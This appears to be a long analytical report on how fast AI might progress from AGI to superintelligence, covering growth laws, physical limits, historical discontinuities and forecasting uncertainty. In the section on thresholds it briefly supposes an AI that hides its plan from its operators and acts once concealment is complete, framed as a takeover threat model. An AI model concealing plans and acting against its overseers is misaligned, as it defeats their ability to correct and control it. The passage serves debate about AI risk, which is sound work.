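Spending on AI hardware can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for another decade without extraordinary growth in the world economy. Developers also need electricity, land, water and rare materials, and their chips sit idle when data moves too slowly between processors and memory. AI can offset these constraints by earning more revenue and by making chips and software more efficient.

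Progress wouldn't stop at once if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Limits on spending would therefore slow progress much more if it depends on ever-larger training runs than if it comes mainly from better software. But these two cases overlap, since progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

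Governments or companies could also slow AI deliberately after an accident, a serious misuse or a public backlash. The tools include licences for training runs above a certain size, compulsory tests before release and caps on capability. Genewein and colleagues argue that one visible disaster could change public opinion, legal liability and regulation together, making further scaling politically impossible while it was still technically feasible. Economic and military competition discourages such limits. If one country acts alone, development may move elsewhere, and countries have rarely agreed on central control of a technology.

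A modest slowdown might be enough to prevent an explosion. In Tadepalli's model, keeping efficiency returns at or below 1 prevents one, whatever happens to capability. That requires a reduction of about 6% from his central estimate of 1.07, but 60% from the top of his 95% interval, so regulators could badly misjudge how strict to be. They would also have to detect software improvements inside companies, which is much harder than counting chips.

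### Help from chips and the wider economy

Many of these limits assume a fixed stock of chips and a fixed budget, but both can change over several years. AI can design better chips, robots can help build factories, and a larger economy can pay for more research. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, innovations in one sector raise the productivity of research in others (a technological loop), and higher output finances more research (an economic loop). Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

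Two technologies can do this even if neither could do it alone. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of hardware, and suppose that

dS/dt = S^0.8·H^0.3

dH/dt = H^0.8·S^0.3

If only software (S) improves, its growth exponent is 0.8, so its percentage growth rate falls. The same is true if only hardware (H) improves. But if both start at the same level and improve together, S and H stay equal, and each grows at a rate proportional to S^1.1. This exponent is above 1, so both accelerate towards a singularity.

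Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements, but their order fits the historical record, since returns to research on chips have been several times higher than most estimates of returns to research on software.

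The strongest loops are also the slowest, because they depend on building factories. If software research ran short of computing power, progress could slow for several years before new factories sped it up again. That recovery also depends on AI taking over enough work outside software. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept this in principle, but note that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

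### How far software could improve

Even a very productive loop must eventually end, and the current approach to AI might reach its limits before then. Genewein and colleagues observe that letting today's models think for longer improves their answers only up to a point. Larger models and more data also eventually bring diminishing returns, because every design builds in assumptions that help at first but later limit what the system can learn. Some persistent faults, such as confident false statements, may come from training on a fixed collection of data. Developers have so far reduced such faults by adding new stages and tools to the same basic design, but they may need to replace that design completely.

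A more fundamental limit might come from training on human writing. Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposes that systems trained this way can recombine human concepts but can't form truly new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only pre-Newtonian science, could reason its way to general relativity. This is a thought experiment, not a result. AI has since proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, which shows that it can go well beyond what people have worked out, although people had already supplied the concepts used to state the conjecture.

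If Lerchner is right, AI might have to develop new concepts through contact with the physical world. The speed of experiments would then limit progress, and some experiments depend on chemical reactions or living organisms that AI can't speed up. Large groups of AGI systems might still outperform human organisations by dividing up the work, even if no single system became much cleverer than a person.

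Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much more efficient training could become if no such barrier exists. It puts a human's lifetime learning at about 10^24 operations and assumes that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each training operation were as useful as one in the brain, training could become at least 100,000 times as efficient. But the GPT-6 figure is an extrapolation, and if a model of that ability needed only 10^27 operations, the gap would shrink to 1,000-fold.

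The brain is unlikely to be the limit, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and have to communicate through language. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that better data and algorithms could add another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. That would bring the total gain to between 10^9 and 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12. If software kept improving threefold a year, as algorithms have recently, a gain of 10^12 would take about 25 years.

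The growth law can be used to estimate how long an explosion would take to use up the same room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month and researchers don't duplicate one another's work. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and the 40 doublings needed for a trillionfold gain take about nine months. The first millionfold gain would take more than eight of those months and the second less than one. If r were 3.6, the trillionfold gain would take two and a half months. If r were 0.4, there would be no explosion, and software efficiency would double only three times in the first year.

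These durations are too short, because r would fall as the ceiling approached and each round needs some minimum time. If no doubling could take less than a week, the central case would last about 13 months instead of nine. Raising the ceiling from 10^9 to 10^15 would add more than four months with this minimum, but only about a week without it, because the last doublings would then take hours.

Estimates of the ceiling are mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far software might surpass the brain, then had others review the answers. In a reply to a reader, one of them called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range, with more weight on dramatic explosions, would be reasonable.

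### Chips, energy and the speed of light

Hardware also has limits. Today's chips can perform about 10^13 operations per joule, and Forethought cites an estimate that the current technology could improve about 200-fold. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, sets a higher ceiling of at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each operation erases ten bits, a chip at that limit could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

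Energy limits how many chips can run. AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimates.

| Source of growth | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | 10^12, possibly more |
| More efficient chips, down to Landauer's limit | about 10^6 |
| AI's share of electricity | 100× |
| Solar power captured on Earth | 3,000× |
| All the energy the Sun emits | a further 10^9 |

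Software and better chips together could increase effective compute by a factor of 10^18. Using the energy captured on Earth would raise this to 10^23, and using the Sun's whole output would raise it to 10^32. These limits are far beyond current capabilities, but at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent years, effective compute would reach even the highest in 32 years. Faster growth would reach it sooner.

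More effective compute doesn't make every problem solvable. Perfect chess, for example, requires searching a game tree far too large for any computer, including one running an ASI. But current programs play far better than any human while searching only a small part of the tree. Genewein and colleagues conclude that proofs that a problem can't be solved exactly are often a poor guide to how well computers can approximate a solution. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

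A civilisation that had used all the Sun's energy could still expand to other stars, but no faster than light. After t years, it could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If resources are spread evenly through space, they can therefore grow no faster than t³. This is an exponent of 2/3 in the growth law, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. At this limit, after a century of expansion the next doubling takes 26 years, and after a millennium it takes 260. Distant computers could add little to a fast improvement loop, because a message to a machine 100 light-years away and its reply would take 200 years.

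## Whether progress after AGI comes smoothly or in jumps

AI could improve enormously before reaching physical limits, through many small gains or a few large jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects mostly small gains, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects at least one enormous jump. They have argued about this for years.

### The case for a smooth climb

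Christiano mainly argues that someone will almost always build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first. If an AI could transform the world, a somewhat weaker one would already be worth a lot of money, so companies would have built and sold it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the pattern with a graph of British economic output, in which even the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve.

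Competition should also make progress smoother. When only a few hobbyists work on a problem, a large company can leap ahead by assigning a team to it. This is much harder when many companies are spending billions on it, because they have already found the easy improvements. Christiano thinks the best system in a field rarely improves suddenly, although a single project often does, for example when someone fixes a crucial fault.

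He proposes a test based on world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. If takeoff is smooth, output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Growth would average 19% a year for four years before it reached 100%.

Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but it would be very fast by ordinary standards. He has suggested that once AI doubles the speed of AI research as a whole, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into a year.

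He also says takeoff could be abrupt if people refused to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and later changed their minds, because years of unused gains could then arrive at once. A deliberate slowdown could therefore make later progress less smooth.

### The case for thresholds

Yudkowsky agrees that powerful systems have precursors, but he thinks the precursors have much less effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was close to that point but produced almost no power. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but don't have a tenth of our technology. He concludes that a fairly small change to a brain can produce new abilities in many fields at once, and that AI developers may come across a similar change.

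Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for inventing technology, so there was no pressure for that ability to improve step by step. Developers do try to make every AI system useful, so he expects general ability to appear early, in a weak form. Yudkowsky thinks this only explains why progress was uneven in evolution and is not a reason to expect smooth progress in AI.

A single missing component can also hold back a system whose other parts already work. For example, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on software that preserved its reasoning between requests. This is only one test, but it shows how much one addition can improve a system's performance.

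Other thresholds lie outside the AI. An AI that wants to act against its operators' wishes has a strong reason to wait if it can hide only 95% of its plan, but it can act once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability then produces a large change in behaviour. Regulation can have a similar effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes many months. Yudkowsky therefore expects economic growth to look fairly normal until an AI can get around such obstacles, at which point he expects it to cause human extinction.

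### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a disagreement that would resolve early, but in 2021 they found one about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI tested its model under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to an announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Some followers of the bet questioned whether these results met its formal conditions, but AI had clearly reached the gold-medal standard.

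Yudkowsky had thought the result twice as likely as Christiano did, so under Christiano's proposed scoring rule, the weight given to Yudkowsky's forecasts relative to Christiano's should now double. If AI had failed, the relative weight of Christiano's forecasts would have risen by only about 10%. Christiano added that neither of them had studied the question carefully, so a smaller adjustment would also be reasonable.

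The gold medal is better evidence that progress was fast than that it was abrupt, because the models passed a cut-off without a comparable jump in mathematical ability. Specialised systems had already solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for the average gold medallist. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano had given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

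Christiano's prediction about coding has been more accurate. He expected weak coding assistants to become gradually more useful and to speed up AI research well before any explosion. The shares of coding and research work done by AI at Anthropic and OpenAI have risen very fast, but through many intermediate levels. Yudkowsky's doubts about the economy have also held up so far, since world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

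But a smooth beginning is weak evidence against a later jump. Christiano tries to estimate its strength by supposing that those who expect a jump think it equally likely to come in each tenfold range of annual AI revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion. If revenue passes $1 billion without a jump, a third of those ranges are ruled out, and the odds of smooth progress over a jump rise by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, the total factor is 3. Critics reply that a theory about AGI implies nothing about how much earlier software will earn. If so, Christiano's calculation doesn't count against the theory, but slow sales of earlier systems couldn't have counted in its favour either.

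### Jumps in older technologies

History offers more cases, though none involves AGI. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in older technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020). It measured each advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

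Grace (2020) found 88 sudden jumps across 38 trends, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, although 18 of the trends had none. A single event often affected several trends. Ten events clearly put a technology more than 100 years ahead of its previous trend, five clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead, and 48 other cases are less certain.

Some of the largest jumps came from a new physical principle. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead in message speed. Other jumps came mainly from a decision to build something unusually large. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record height, because the record had risen so slowly for so long.

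A new approach can also change the trend that follows. In 1987, a new class of superconductors put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and the record then rose about 14 times as fast as before. By contrast, penicillin produced no jump in the trend in US syphilis deaths, and the ratings of chess programs did not jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on only two years of competition results, so the evidence is weak.

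Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others:

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of at least 10 years | With a jump of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Basic physical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product at its main purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 2 | 0 |
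| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

This pattern fits Christiano's argument, because developers work hardest on their product's main purpose, while a single feature can improve suddenly when someone decides to pursue it. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the cost data are weak. But six performance trends are too few to settle the question.

The number of discontinuities also depends on the trend that AI Impacts assumed. It found eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed a linear or exponential trend, and none when it assumed a hyperbolic one. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous passenger ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend and 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. If AI progress becomes hyperbolic, forecasters who extrapolate an exponential trend will see jumps where growth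 is smooth.

### How far the base rate carries over

In the AI Impacts study, 32% of trends had at least one clear discontinuity equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. This overstates how common such discontinuities are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey in which 12 of 50 technologies had a big discontinuity, and assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would put the rate at 8%.

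Both percentages cover long periods, but the transition from AGI to ASI might take only a few years. Each trend in the AI Impacts study averaged 0.001 large, clear discontinuities a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. If the same rate applied to AI, a sudden jump of a century's worth of progress would be very unlikely.

But a jump in AI could be far smaller than ten years of progress and still matter. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even a moderate discontinuity, meaning ten years of progress at once, would require a sudden gain of 140 points. That is almost nine times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Since ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points, a 140-point gain would equal a roughly two-billion-fold increase in effective compute. A jump of a single year's progress would be nearly as large as the gap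 between those two models, but historical counts of ten-year jumps would exclude it.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview may be an example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* credits it with more than eight months of progress in two, which put it at least six months ahead of the earlier pace. AI Impacts' method would not count this as a discontinuity, but a company planning its safety tests around the old trend would have had half a year less to prepare them than it expected.

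AGI may not be comparable to ordinary technologies. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that nobody has experience of developing AGI, and that carefully chosen examples can support almost any conclusion. Every new technology is unprecedented in some way, so a lack of precedent is not a reason to ignore history. But it matters more for AGI, which could design its own successors, unlike ships or telegraph cables. Until there is specific evidence about AI, the historical record is best used as a reason to doubt that any given advance will be a jump.

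### Jumps that come from scores and release dates

Some apparent jumps in AI progress come from how tests are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will complete 11% of tasks. At 90% per step it will complete 35%, and at 99% it will complete 90%. Steady gains in reliability therefore look like a sudden new ability. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some of the "emergent" abilities of larger models are artefacts of this kind.

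A change that the scoring rule exaggerates can still matter, because a system's usefulness can jump while its ability improves smoothly. A company that needs all ten steps done correctly can't use a system that fails most of the time, but it may replace a whole process once the system becomes reliable.

The timing of releases can also create an apparent jump. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* points out that the medal-winning model was unreleased and was not the forthcoming GPT-5. If a company's models improve gradually by 14 points over a year in which it releases nothing, the public will see a 14-point jump at the next release. Regular releases can also hide a real jump if the company withholds its best model and releases weaker ones. Public scores are therefore poor evidence of how smooth progress is inside a company.

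### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Whether progress is smooth may also depend on what drives it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could operate at the same time and reinforce one another.

Scaling, the use of more computing power, more data and larger models, gives the strongest reason to expect smooth progress. Within a model family, performance at small scales has often predicted performance at much larger scales, though such predictions have failed in some settings. The inputs also grow fairly steadily, because companies need time to build chips and power stations. But Genewein and colleagues leave open whether greater scale will produce a qualitative leap.

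Paradigm shifts, such as a new architecture or way of training, are the most likely source of jumps. Genewein and colleagues think these shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, and expect them mainly when the existing approach stops improving. A shift may therefore follow a plateau, which would make the jump look larger. But the first version of a new method often performs worse than a mature version of the old one, in which case it replaces the old one gradually. Most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes, and only a few came from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

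The third route is to combine many AGI systems into a collective that outperforms any human organisation. Human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. If results improve steadily as the number of agents grows, this route will be fairly smooth. Progress could jump, however, if a company took chips away from other work to run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours, or if a better way of coordinating agents spread to millions of existing copies at once. Today's collectives gain mostly from working in parallel and very little from specialisation, so specialisation may still offer a large improvement, though nobody yet knows which tasks would benefit.

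Recursive improvement is harder to classify as smooth or sudden. In the simple growth laws, even an explosion follows a smooth curve. Yudkowsky objects that a feedback loop behaves very differently on either side of a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, and grows if it leads to 1.001.

The comparison also shows why crossing the threshold may not be enough for a jump. A quantity that multiplies by 1.001 each round grows only 2.7-fold in a thousand rounds. Neutrons complete a round in a tiny fraction of a second, but a thousand rounds of AI improvement at three months each would take 250 years. AI progress would change abruptly only if the gain per round rose well above the threshold or the rounds became much shorter. Both could happen if each new model made research substantially easier, but developers would see that change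 if they measured research productivity.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI could improve itself, which they compare to human evolution. AI can write better code and designs, as genetic evolution improves bodies. It can produce papers, tools and training data for later systems to use, as culture does. Groups of agents can also specialise and use the resources this saves to grow larger. Useful data and tools can accumulate daily, while a better model design usually has to wait for the next training run, so the first kind of improvement should come in larger steps than the second. There is no historical record from which to estimate how the three would combine.

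Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of artificial superintelligence (ASI). They find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, because several obstacles would have to prove insurmountable at about the same point. Their forecast doesn't account for an intelligence explosion, which they can't rule out and which could make the transition much faster.

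### Steady growth with abrupt changes between modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson models the history of the world economy as three successive modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Growth is smooth within each mode, but its rate jumps roughly a hundredfold from one mode to the next. He suggests that another mode might begin within a century and double output in days rather than years, though he stresses that the data are weak.

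Christiano sees continuous acceleration in much the same history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. The largest speedup between consecutive doublings, from 600 years to 200, was threefold. But Hanson's change from farming to industry could look similar if it was spread over several doublings. The list also shows that acceleration stopped in the 1970s, which would be unexpected under either a simple hyperbola or a single switch of growth mode.

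Kokotajlo applied Christiano's test to history by looking for periods when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. In one borderline case, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. Kokotajlo does not count it because output had doubled by 1200 and then fallen, so part of the later growth was a recovery.

An economy can fail this test even when AI grows smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stays constant. Total output grows by 9% in the first year, 83% in the second and 452% in the third, so the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. A small, fast-growing sector has little effect on the total until it is almost as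 large as everything else, which is also why Hanson's modes can change abruptly.

### A series of changes

Genewein and colleagues suspect that AGI will bring a series of transformative changes, not just one, because AI could keep producing breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. Even smooth progress in AI can cause separate changes, because different uses of AI become practical at different levels of ability and cost.

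Suppose an AI can do one job at ten times the cost of a person and another at a thousand times. If the cost of running it falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, it will match the cost of a person after about 20 months in the first job and about five years in the second. The change may seem sudden to people in each profession. Genewein and colleagues call the spread of cheap, interchangeable AI work "cognitive industrialization", and argue that it could transform much of the economy even if the best models stopped improving.

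They give examples of work that AI can already do at great expense. It has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. If anyone could order such work for a few dollars, companies would maintain software differently, and defenders would have to repair flaws before attackers found them. Better models would bring further changes, and a jump in ability could bring several at once.

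## Why faster growth is harder to forecast

Progress can be hard to forecast even if it never jumps. The growth law dA/dt = k·A^p gives smooth curves, but a difference in p too small to detect in the early years eventually makes an enormous difference to capability.

### Four curves that start alike

The curves below again start at A = 1 with k = 0.693 per year.

| Time | p = 1.00 | p = 1.05 | p = 1.10 | p = 1.15 |
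|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 4 years | 16 | 20 | 26 | 36 |
| 6 years | 64 | 106 | 216 | 677 |
| 8 years | 256 | 660 | 3,250 | 145,000 |
| Date of infinity | never | 29 years | 14 years | 10 years |

After two years, neighbouring curves differ by only 5% or 6%, and few measures of AI capability are accurate enough to tell them apart. After eight years, the highest value is more than 500 times the lowest.

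In practice, forecasters also have to estimate k from the same record. An exponential curve with k = 0.746 matches the p = 1.10 curve at the start and after two years, and stays within 3% in between. After eight years, it reaches about 390, while the p = 1.10 curve reaches 3,250.

The exponents in the table span only 0.15, but the uncertainty is far wider. The narrowest of Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for the returns to research runs from 0.73 to 2.09. Chan and colleagues' averages imply that β is about 1, in which case p covers almost the same range. With the same starting point, an exponent of 0.73 would bring capability to about 30 after eight years, while an exponent of 2.09 would bring it to infinity after 16 months.

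### How errors grow

Now suppose a forecaster knows p but overestimates k by 10%. This table shows the forecast as a multiple of the true value.

| Years ahead | Linear growth (p = 0) | Exponential growth (p = 1) | Singular growth (p = 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 13 | 1.09 | 2.5 | 32 billion |

Capability in these equations depends on k multiplied by time, so a forecast with k 10% too high always runs 10% ahead of schedule. After ten years, it is a year ahead. By then the forecast is 9% too high under linear growth and 100% too high under exponential growth. On the singular curve, it is 13 times the true value, and soon afterwards it reaches infinity while the true value is still finite.

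A forecaster who suspects singular growth will do better to estimate when AI will pass some capability threshold than how capable it will be in a given year. In the first example, capability reaches one million after 19.9, 14.4, 10.8 or 8.4 years, depending on the exponent. The longest wait is only 2.4 times the shortest, although the capability levels in year eight differ more than 500-fold.

Even ordinary exponential growth is harder to forecast when it is fast. If a forecast gets the growth rate wrong by 10%, it will be off by a factor of two after ten doublings. Ten doublings take ten years if capability doubles every year, but only ten months if it doubles every month, which might happen once AI does all the research and each round of improvement is as short as it can be.

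Estimates of current growth rates differ by much more than 10%. Genewein and colleagues cite measurements of training efficiency that range from threefold to sixfold improvement a year. With their figures for hardware and spending, effective compute would grow about 32-billion-fold in ten years at the lower rate and 33-trillion-fold at the higher one.

### Why averages say little

If a forecaster thinks the four exponents in the first example are equally likely, the mean forecast for year eight is about 37,000. That is 11 times the value for p = 1.10 and a quarter of the value for p = 1.15, so someone who prepared for the mean would be badly prepared in every case. The median is somewhere between 660 and 3,250, which does not reflect the one-in-four chance of 145,000.

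By year ten the mean is infinite because the p = 1.15 curve has passed its singularity. The other three curves are still finite, at about 1,000, 5,000 and 135,000. After 14.4 years, half of the probability is at infinity, so the median no longer has a definite value either.

Adding a ceiling makes the mean finite but not much more useful, because the mean then depends mostly on a guess about the ceiling. The mean forecast for year ten is about 285,000 if capability can't exceed one million, and 250 million if the ceiling is one billion.

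Genewein and colleagues also warn that a mean or median forecast may not be very useful for making decisions when growth is exponential or hyperbolic. They recommend running several different models side by side, tracking indicators of how far AI has automated research, and revising the forecasts often. They expect this work to become a substantial research field.

They also warn that the gap between how fast research effort grows and how fast research gets harder is difficult to measure early on. If research effort grows by 50% a year and the effort needed for a given amount of progress grows by 45%, the pace of progress rises by about 3% a year. But if each growth factor, 1.50 and 1.45, could be wrong by 5% in either direction, the change in pace could be anywhere from a 6% fall to a 14% rise each year. After ten years, progress could be half as fast as today or almost four times as fast.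 Both growth rates may also change during that time.

### Ceilings that don't show yet

The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and gives almost no information about the ceiling. Acceleration can make a ceiling even harder to notice. If p is 1.10 and the ceiling is 1,000, the percentage growth rate keeps rising until capability reaches 91. An observer would see only acceleration until then, but capability would pass half the ceiling about two years later.

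Forecasters also don't know what would end an intelligence explosion. Ord lists several possibilities, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, and flaws in the system that starts the process. He criticises discussions that tacitly assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Progress might stop far below that level, and different explosions might stop at different levels.

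### What a finite record can prove

Ord notes that measurements over a limited range of capability can't show whether a singularity is coming unless one assumes a form for f(A), the rate of improvement at each level of capability. As capability grows toward infinity, slow growth at some levels can be offset by much faster growth at others.

Two hypothetical examples show how past growth can mislead forecasters. In the first, f(A) follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5 until capability reaches 1,000, which takes 2.8 years. Some limit then holds the percentage growth rate constant, so capability doubles every 11.5 days but never becomes infinite. In the second, the exponent is 0.9, and capability takes 14.4 years to reach 1,000. A discovery then raises the exponent to 1.2, and capability becomes infinite 14.4 years later. Anyone who extrapolated from growth up to 1,000 would wrongly predict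 a singularity in the first example and no singularity in the second.

Treating progress as a series of rounds doesn't make it easier to forecast, because the total time and the total gain both depend on rounds that haven't happened yet.

One could say the same of almost any scientific law, since every record is finite. Measurements can still change how likely a singularity seems. Suppose we start by giving a singularity a 50% chance, and expect to measure an exponent above 1 in 80% of the cases that lead to a singularity and 40% of those that don't. Measuring one then raises the probability of a singularity to 67%. Ord treats such measurements as limited evidence. He would also look at how the exponent has been changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten each round.

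His result also matters less for practical questions than for questions about infinity. A government that wants to know whether AI research could soon run at ten times today's pace needs the growth law to hold for only eight or nine doublings. A good measurement of the exponent would help a lot in answering that question, even if the law failed later. But current measurements are rough, and Ord points out that these models are extremely sensitive near the borderline between one kind of growth and another. He sees this as a problem for companies' internal tests and for regulation, because a rule that applies only during an explosion can't be used until someone establishes that one is under way.

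### Growth depends on the measure

The shape of a growth curve depends partly on the scale. As a simple example, the table shows an imaginary chess program that starts 400 Elo points below a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year. The table ignores draws.

| Year | Rating relative to the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | even | 50% |
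| 16 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 24 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same program. Its rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially at 33% a year, and its share of games won follows an S-shaped curve. Judged by the share of games won, progress appears to have almost stopped by year 24, even though the odds are still growing as fast as ever.

Changing the scale used to measure progress can turn acceleration into slowdown. In Ord's example, a score rises as the tenth power of time, so it gains more each year, but its logarithm gains less each year. It is therefore hard to say whether AI capability shows increasing or diminishing returns unless there is a reason to prefer one scale.

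Taking logarithms can't create or remove a singularity, but other changes of scale can. Physicists had a similar problem with black holes. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description, some terms became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape, and also at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the choice of coordinates caused the infinity at the horizon but not the one at the centre.

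METR's time horizon could produce an infinity of the harmless kind. Suppose an AI fails on average 0.10 times per hour of work, and developers reduce this rate by 0.02 every year. Its 50% time horizon starts at 6.9 hours and rises to 8.7, 11.6, 17.3 and 34.7 hours after one, two, three and four years. After five years, the failure rate reaches zero and the time horizon becomes infinite. The curve is an exact hyperbola, and fitting the growth law to it would give p = 2, even though the failure rate only fell by the same amount each year.

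Measurements would stop well before that point, because the longest tasks in METR's test take a person 16 hours. Even a system with an infinite score might learn slowly or lack creativity. Ord also doubts that such a score would come with ever-shorter rounds of research, since it measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

Effective compute has a similar weakness. Ord thinks even unlimited computing power might not help much in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

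There is no agreed measure of intelligence to use instead. Some researchers measure what a system can do, while François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, measures how efficiently it learns new skills. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a universal score that averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. This score precisely defines a continuum of intelligence, but nobody can calculate it exactly.

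### The argument over perplexity

The choice of measure became a practical question in late 2026, when the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed how to pace AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies share a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, falls as the model improves.

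Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1 for the later model. A modest improvement in prediction therefore accompanied a very large gain in capability. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

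Nobody has a theory that predicts which capabilities appear at which loss. Yudkowsky made this point about OpenAI's graph (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). So even if we could forecast the loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know what the next model could do.

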